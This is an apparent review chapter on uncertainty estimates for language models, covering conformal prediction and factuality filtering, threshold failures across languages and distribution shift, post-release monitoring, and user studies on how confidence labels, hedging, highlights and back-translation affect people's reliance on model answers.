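With dropout used to estimate uncertainty, the original ranges contained only 24% of human scores instead of the intended 90%. The conformal ranges contained 90.0% but were eight times as wide.

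The 90% coverage is an average over 16 language pairs. Coverage was 98% for English to Chinese but 81% for Tamil to English. It fell below 50% for the worst translations, so the range was least reliable where readers most needed a warning. Calculating a separate $q$ for each language pair brought coverage for every pair to between 89% and 92%. Calculating a separate $q$ for bad translations worked much less well, because choosing the right $q$ requires knowing beforehand that a translation is bad.

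### Filtering a language model's claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced a method that removes doubtful claims from long answers until the remaining claims are probably all true. A developer scores every claim in a set of labelled answers and finds, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. With 100 labelled answers and a target of 90%, she uses the 91st lowest of these thresholds. On average, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims.

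An answer counts as a success even if the filter removes all its claims. If the filter empties 40 of 100 answers and 50 of the other 60 are entirely true, it meets its 90% target, but 10 of the 60 answers that still contain text (17%) include a false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions, using models that had reference texts. High targets left many answers empty or nearly empty.

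The guarantee also failed when the labelled claims came from GPT-4 but the new ones came from another model, most clearly in maths. In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced up to half of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims of this kind to the labelled data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The filter is limited by the quality of its scores, but these can be improved without much computation. Small models that only check whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the language models' own scores with less than a hundredth of the computation.

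### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that if the labelled cases and the new ones were shuffled together, they would be statistically indistinguishable. Small differences can break this assumption. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* set thresholds for a fine-tuned version of Laya, then tested them on further requests from the same public dataset. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and a 99% guarantee made with Learn then Test failed in 30% of samples. Typing mistakes lowered Jev's accuracy on English requests only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but a 95% guarantee then failed in 75% of samples.

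Even when the assumption holds, a guarantee on average can hide a failure in one group. If 90% of requests are in English and 10% are in Swahili, a model that answers 97% of the English requests and only 77% of the Swahili ones correctly still has an overall accuracy of 95%. When the same paper set Jev's threshold on English requests, the 95% guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional varieties. Jev's calibration error was at most 0.03 in all 51, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the problem.

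A shared threshold can also fail people by withholding too many answers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three decision models on the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of the requests automatically in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Its answer to "hey siri what's the time" was correct in all three languages, but the probability was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Few of the accepted answers were wrong in any language, so the main disadvantage for Swahili and Javanese speakers was the time spent waiting for a person.

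When Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language to a 5% error rate with the simple rule, about half the thresholds missed that target on new data, and English still had 17 to 19 points more coverage than the average of the other languages. Translating requests into English first reduced the gap to about one point at the 0.9 threshold. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) offers a claim filter whose guarantee holds within each group, but every group needs enough labelled examples of its own.

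### Checks after release

Reviewers normally see only outputs that score below the threshold, so errors above it go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. The simplest check is to have people label a random sample of released outputs. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If a sample of 300 contains none, it is below about 1%. A developer who serves several languages or tasks needs a separate sample for each, because a mostly English sample will include too few Swahili answers to show how often those are wrong.

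*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends measuring how many machine errors reviewers accept, how many correct outputs they wrongly change and how often they agree with each other. It also advises against relaxing a threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the requirements, people should keep reviewing everything.

With fresh labels, the developer can reset the threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* simulated changing data and found that, when a change made the model worse, choosing a new threshold for each period kept the promised accuracy more often than the other repairs tested. An automatic retraining scheme did not meet the paper's preregistered success criterion.

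Developers need to retest everything, including the threshold, when the model version changes, but those who rent a model may not know when that happens. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's name for the model did not identify a particular version. Developers would detect most changes that matter by sending the same few hundred labelled requests every week and comparing the answers and probabilities with earlier ones.

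## What happens when users see the estimate

A developer can show users the estimate and let them decide, instead of withholding doubtful outputs. The English speaker can act on a reliable warning by not sending the leaflet. The person asking about the bridge would still not know the year, though she could try to look it up. The value of an estimate therefore depends on how accurate it is, what the user takes it to mean, and what else she can do.

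### Fluent explanations and stated doubt

Most users see only a model's text, so they have to judge from it how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The table compares the AUROC of people's estimates with that of the models' internal signals, which were token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia.

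| | Internal signal | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The same level of trust would be closer to the models' actual accuracy on easier questions.

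In the second experiment, the models began their replies with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text didn't help people spot errors. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

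The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments for which the two happened to match. Compared with the first experiment, people's estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant had used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the simulation can't show how people would respond after getting used to one.

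Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

A short calculation shows why better confidence may not help here. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject sees an answer with a chance $p$ of being right. The other three options have an average chance of $(1-p)/3$ each, so switching pays only if

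$$\frac{1-p}{3} > p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1}{4}$$

A model that picks the most probable of four options always gives it at least 25%, so even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, a user who can only guess never has a reason to replace the model's answer with her own. Confidence becomes useful when she knows something about the subject, or can look the answer up, ask someone or leave the question open.

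*Confirmation bias* (2025) found a similar limit when people could talk with the model before answering. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who saw the model's arguments had worse Brier scores than people who didn't (0.376 against 0.329).

### Words, labels and percentages

Similar phrases can affect users quite differently. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. They relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

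Users may also rely on an answer less when the model expresses doubt as its own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. People may read the impersonal version as a comment on the subject rather than on the answer.

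Hedging can also discourage people from accepting correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises evidence that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A developer who measures only how often people accept wrong answers would mistake this drop in acceptance for success.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several ways of displaying confidence. They showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each, in which a chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and some were wrong. Below the answer, participants saw one of the following:

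- nothing
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with a sentence expressing more or less confidence

The effects were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average when the display signalled high confidence and at 3.62, still above the midpoint, when it signalled low confidence. Plain labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but these differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

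The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show whether accurate confidence levels would have improved people's judgments. Participants also rated a picture and had nothing to lose by trusting it, so the results are better evidence about first impressions than about what people would do with a real prescription.

Interviews with eight other users revealed the more basic problem that people understood the estimates differently. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers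 seemed more exact, although percentages earned the least trust in the experiment.

A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right" would rule out most of these misreadings, though Warren and colleagues didn't test that kind of label. Longer explanations may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI system's uncertainty didn't change how confident people were in their decisions, though they were more confident when its uncertainty was lower.

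### Marks on steps and words

A single percentage can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested finer displays with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which had got four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could open links or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no estimate, and the others saw one of three displays:

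- a bar showing one percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- red shading on words, darker where the token probability was lower

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
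| Words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised participants' overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading made people more trusting without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they took unshaded words as approved. In interviews and comments elsewhere, people often ask for this kind of detail, but participants here were divided. Some used the shading to decide what to check, and others found it distracting.

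People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no estimate, and they also opened fewer links. Their agreement with the model hardly changed. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram itself as a form of checking. The bar for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement or checking, but it made people less confident in their own answers.

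None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The researchers didn't select answers for the quality of their estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods provide. They checked only that the displays didn't obviously contradict one another. The bar and the diagram used stated confidence, while the shading used token probabilities, which also reflect the choice of wording. The experiment therefore compares three combinations of estimate and display, and a better estimate might have produced different results with any of the displays.

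Checking the answers was also difficult. One participant reported verifying them carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. For questions like these, a warning that sends people to a search engine may not be enough.

### Translations that users can't read

In the Spanish leaflet experiment, Ki and colleagues compared feedback that judges a translation with feedback that helps users judge it themselves. After deciding without help, participants saw one of four kinds of feedback and decided again:

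- coloured highlights on the Spanish words that an automatic estimator had marked as errors
- a short assessment of the translation written by Llama 3 70B
- the Spanish translated back into English by Google Translate
- a table of questions about the leaflet, with answers taken from the original English and from the back-translation

If the instruction was to keep windows open in English but closed in Spanish, the table might show the question "Should windows be open or closed?" with two different answers. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

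Ki and colleagues defined over-reliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the feedback, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong one. They measured each as a share of all decisions.

| | Final accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model's assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
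| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Participants were correct about 62% of the time before they saw any feedback. Every type of feedback except the highlights significantly improved their accuracy. The table was significantly better than the highlights and the model's assessment, but its advantage over back-translation could be due to chance.

The highlights failed partly because an English speaker who sees a Spanish word in red can't tell what it means, what it should have been or whether the mistake matters. Participants who saw highlights found the task the most mentally demanding, and a quarter of their decisions were wrong and left uncorrected. A back-translation lets them see the problem in English.

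The model's assessment was also in English, but it led people to abandon correct decisions more often than any other feedback did. They still rated it as helpful as the question table, at 4.39 out of 5, so a developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would see no difference between the two.

This comparison changes the source of the feedback along with its form, so it can't show how much of the highlights' failure came from the display. A fairer test would show people the same highlights with an English explanation beside each one, or compare the estimator's highlights with marks made by a bilingual expert. Researchers had also inserted the errors into good human translations, so back-translation may work less well on a machine's own mistakes.

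*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested real machine translations with 65 physicians who didn't know Chinese. They read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and decided whether to give a patient the Chinese version from Google Translate. They first decided without help. Then 30 saw a quality label, and 35 saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English. The label presented an estimator's score as one of three statements, ranging from "consistent with the source" to a warning that significant parts of the meaning were missing.

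The main measure combined accuracy with the physicians' confidence in their decisions, $c_s$, on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s\,\frac{c_s}{5}$$

$S$ is the number of sentences, and $d_s$ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. A confident mistake therefore lowers the score more than a hesitant one. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6 on a scale from −100 to 100. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9. Since both groups judged the same sentences twice, practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain from the labels.

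But the labels were much worse at stopping dangerous translations. The table shows how often physicians made the right decision about some of them.

| Original sentence | Risk of the translation | Quality label | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
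| Epilepsy diagnosis and medication | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

The estimate was clearly at fault here. Bilingual physicians judged nine of the 28 translations to carry at least a moderate risk. The estimator gave its worst label to only two of the nine and labeled two others of the nine consistent with the source, so a physician who read the display correctly and believed those labels still got bad advice.

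Physicians were worse at recognising good translations with back-translation than with quality labels. Translating back into English can add errors, which make a good translation look bad. It can also hide an error if the system happens to repair it. Labels might be preferable for routine messages, where withholding a good translation does about as much harm as sharing a bad one. Back-translation is safer for discharge instructions, where a wrong dose can kill. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also mention a 2021 experiment in which back-translation made people more confident in translations without improving them.

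### The same display with a different estimate

Researchers give different explanations for the disappointing results. Ki and colleagues think the highlights failed because they marked text that users couldn't read. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that overconfident estimates and hard questions were the cause, and Steyvers and colleagues point to users' lack of knowledge. To isolate the effect of the estimate, an experiment has to change the estimate and keep the display the same.

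*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a photo recognition task. The 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average stated confidence differed.

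| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

An estimate that was off by ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. Underconfidence led people to reject good suggestions, and overconfidence led them to accept bad ones. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem.

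In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed participants the right answers during practice. About three quarters then recognised the bias. But they also trusted the AI's suggestions less, rather than just adjusting the percentages, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Warning users that a model tends to be overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for recalibrating the number before showing it.

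With more practice, people can learn to correct a biased estimate. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common dot colour. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information. After each of 50 judgments, participants learned whether they were right. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers equally well in every group.

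| Stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 judgments | Accuracy, last 10 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upward | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downward | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant right | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned which confidence level to use as a cutoff when the scale was shifted. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group never learned to use it well.

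Li and Steyvers modelled how people translate a stated confidence $c$ into their own belief $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This adjustment, which the user makes mentally, is temperature scaling with an added offset. The offset $b$ is the user's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly she responds to its confidence. After each answer, both values change in proportion to the gap between what she expected and what happened. With the average starting values, $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, a user reads a stated 90% as 89%, but she reads 50% as 65% and 30% as about 50%. New users may therefore take low confidence less seriously than they should, which fits the mild reaction to low-confidence signals in the screenshot experiment.

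The learning results are encouraging, but they depend on confidence scores with an AUROC above 0.99, far above what language models usually achieve on factual questions. Participants also learned the truth within seconds, whereas the English speaker may never find out that her neighbour received a bad translation, so she has no way to learn how to adjust the estimate. The developer has to adjust it for her, using checked translations.

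Users' confidence in their own judgment also affects how well they use an AI's advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tried to make people's self-confidence more accurate and found that this clearly improved their use of the advice only when the AI's confidence matched its correctness. Otherwise, correcting people's self-confidence could lead to more mistakes. The paper recommends calibrating the AI first.

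Together with the physicians' results, these experiments suggest fixing the estimate first, because users can't make up for a missing warning and seldom notice a biased one. But a good estimate can still fail if users can't understand the words used to express it, or if they have no better option than the model's answer. None of these experiments gradually raised an estimator's AUROC while keeping the display fixed, so none measured how high it must be for the estimate to be worth showing.

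### What chat and translation products show

Chat products mostly offer general warnings and links. Villavicencio and colleagues describe how the major platforms warn users that their systems can make mistakes. A warning that appears under every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Users can ask for a confidence rating, but few seem to. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that asking for one was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Looking online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were the most common. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice.

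According to Warren and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini commonly present sources as citations or links. Sources are more useful than a percentage to users who open them, because they can supply the right answer as well as a reason to doubt the model's. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at telling when to rely on the model, though they still accepted some wrong answers. But the mere presence of sources also made answers seem more credible, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly.

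Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted they wouldn't open a link if they were in a hurry, and one had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred to see the relevant passage beside the claim. For the question about the bridge, a sentence from a newspaper report of its opening would be easier to check than a link to the newspaper's archive.

Many translation interfaces let users reverse the direction with one click, which makes back-translation easy, although they present it as an ordinary translation rather than a quality check. The English speaker could paste the Spanish into a different service, which is less likely to hide the first one's mistakes by correcting them, and compare the result with her original. She should check numbers, negations and instructions first, because a small difference there can reverse the advice.
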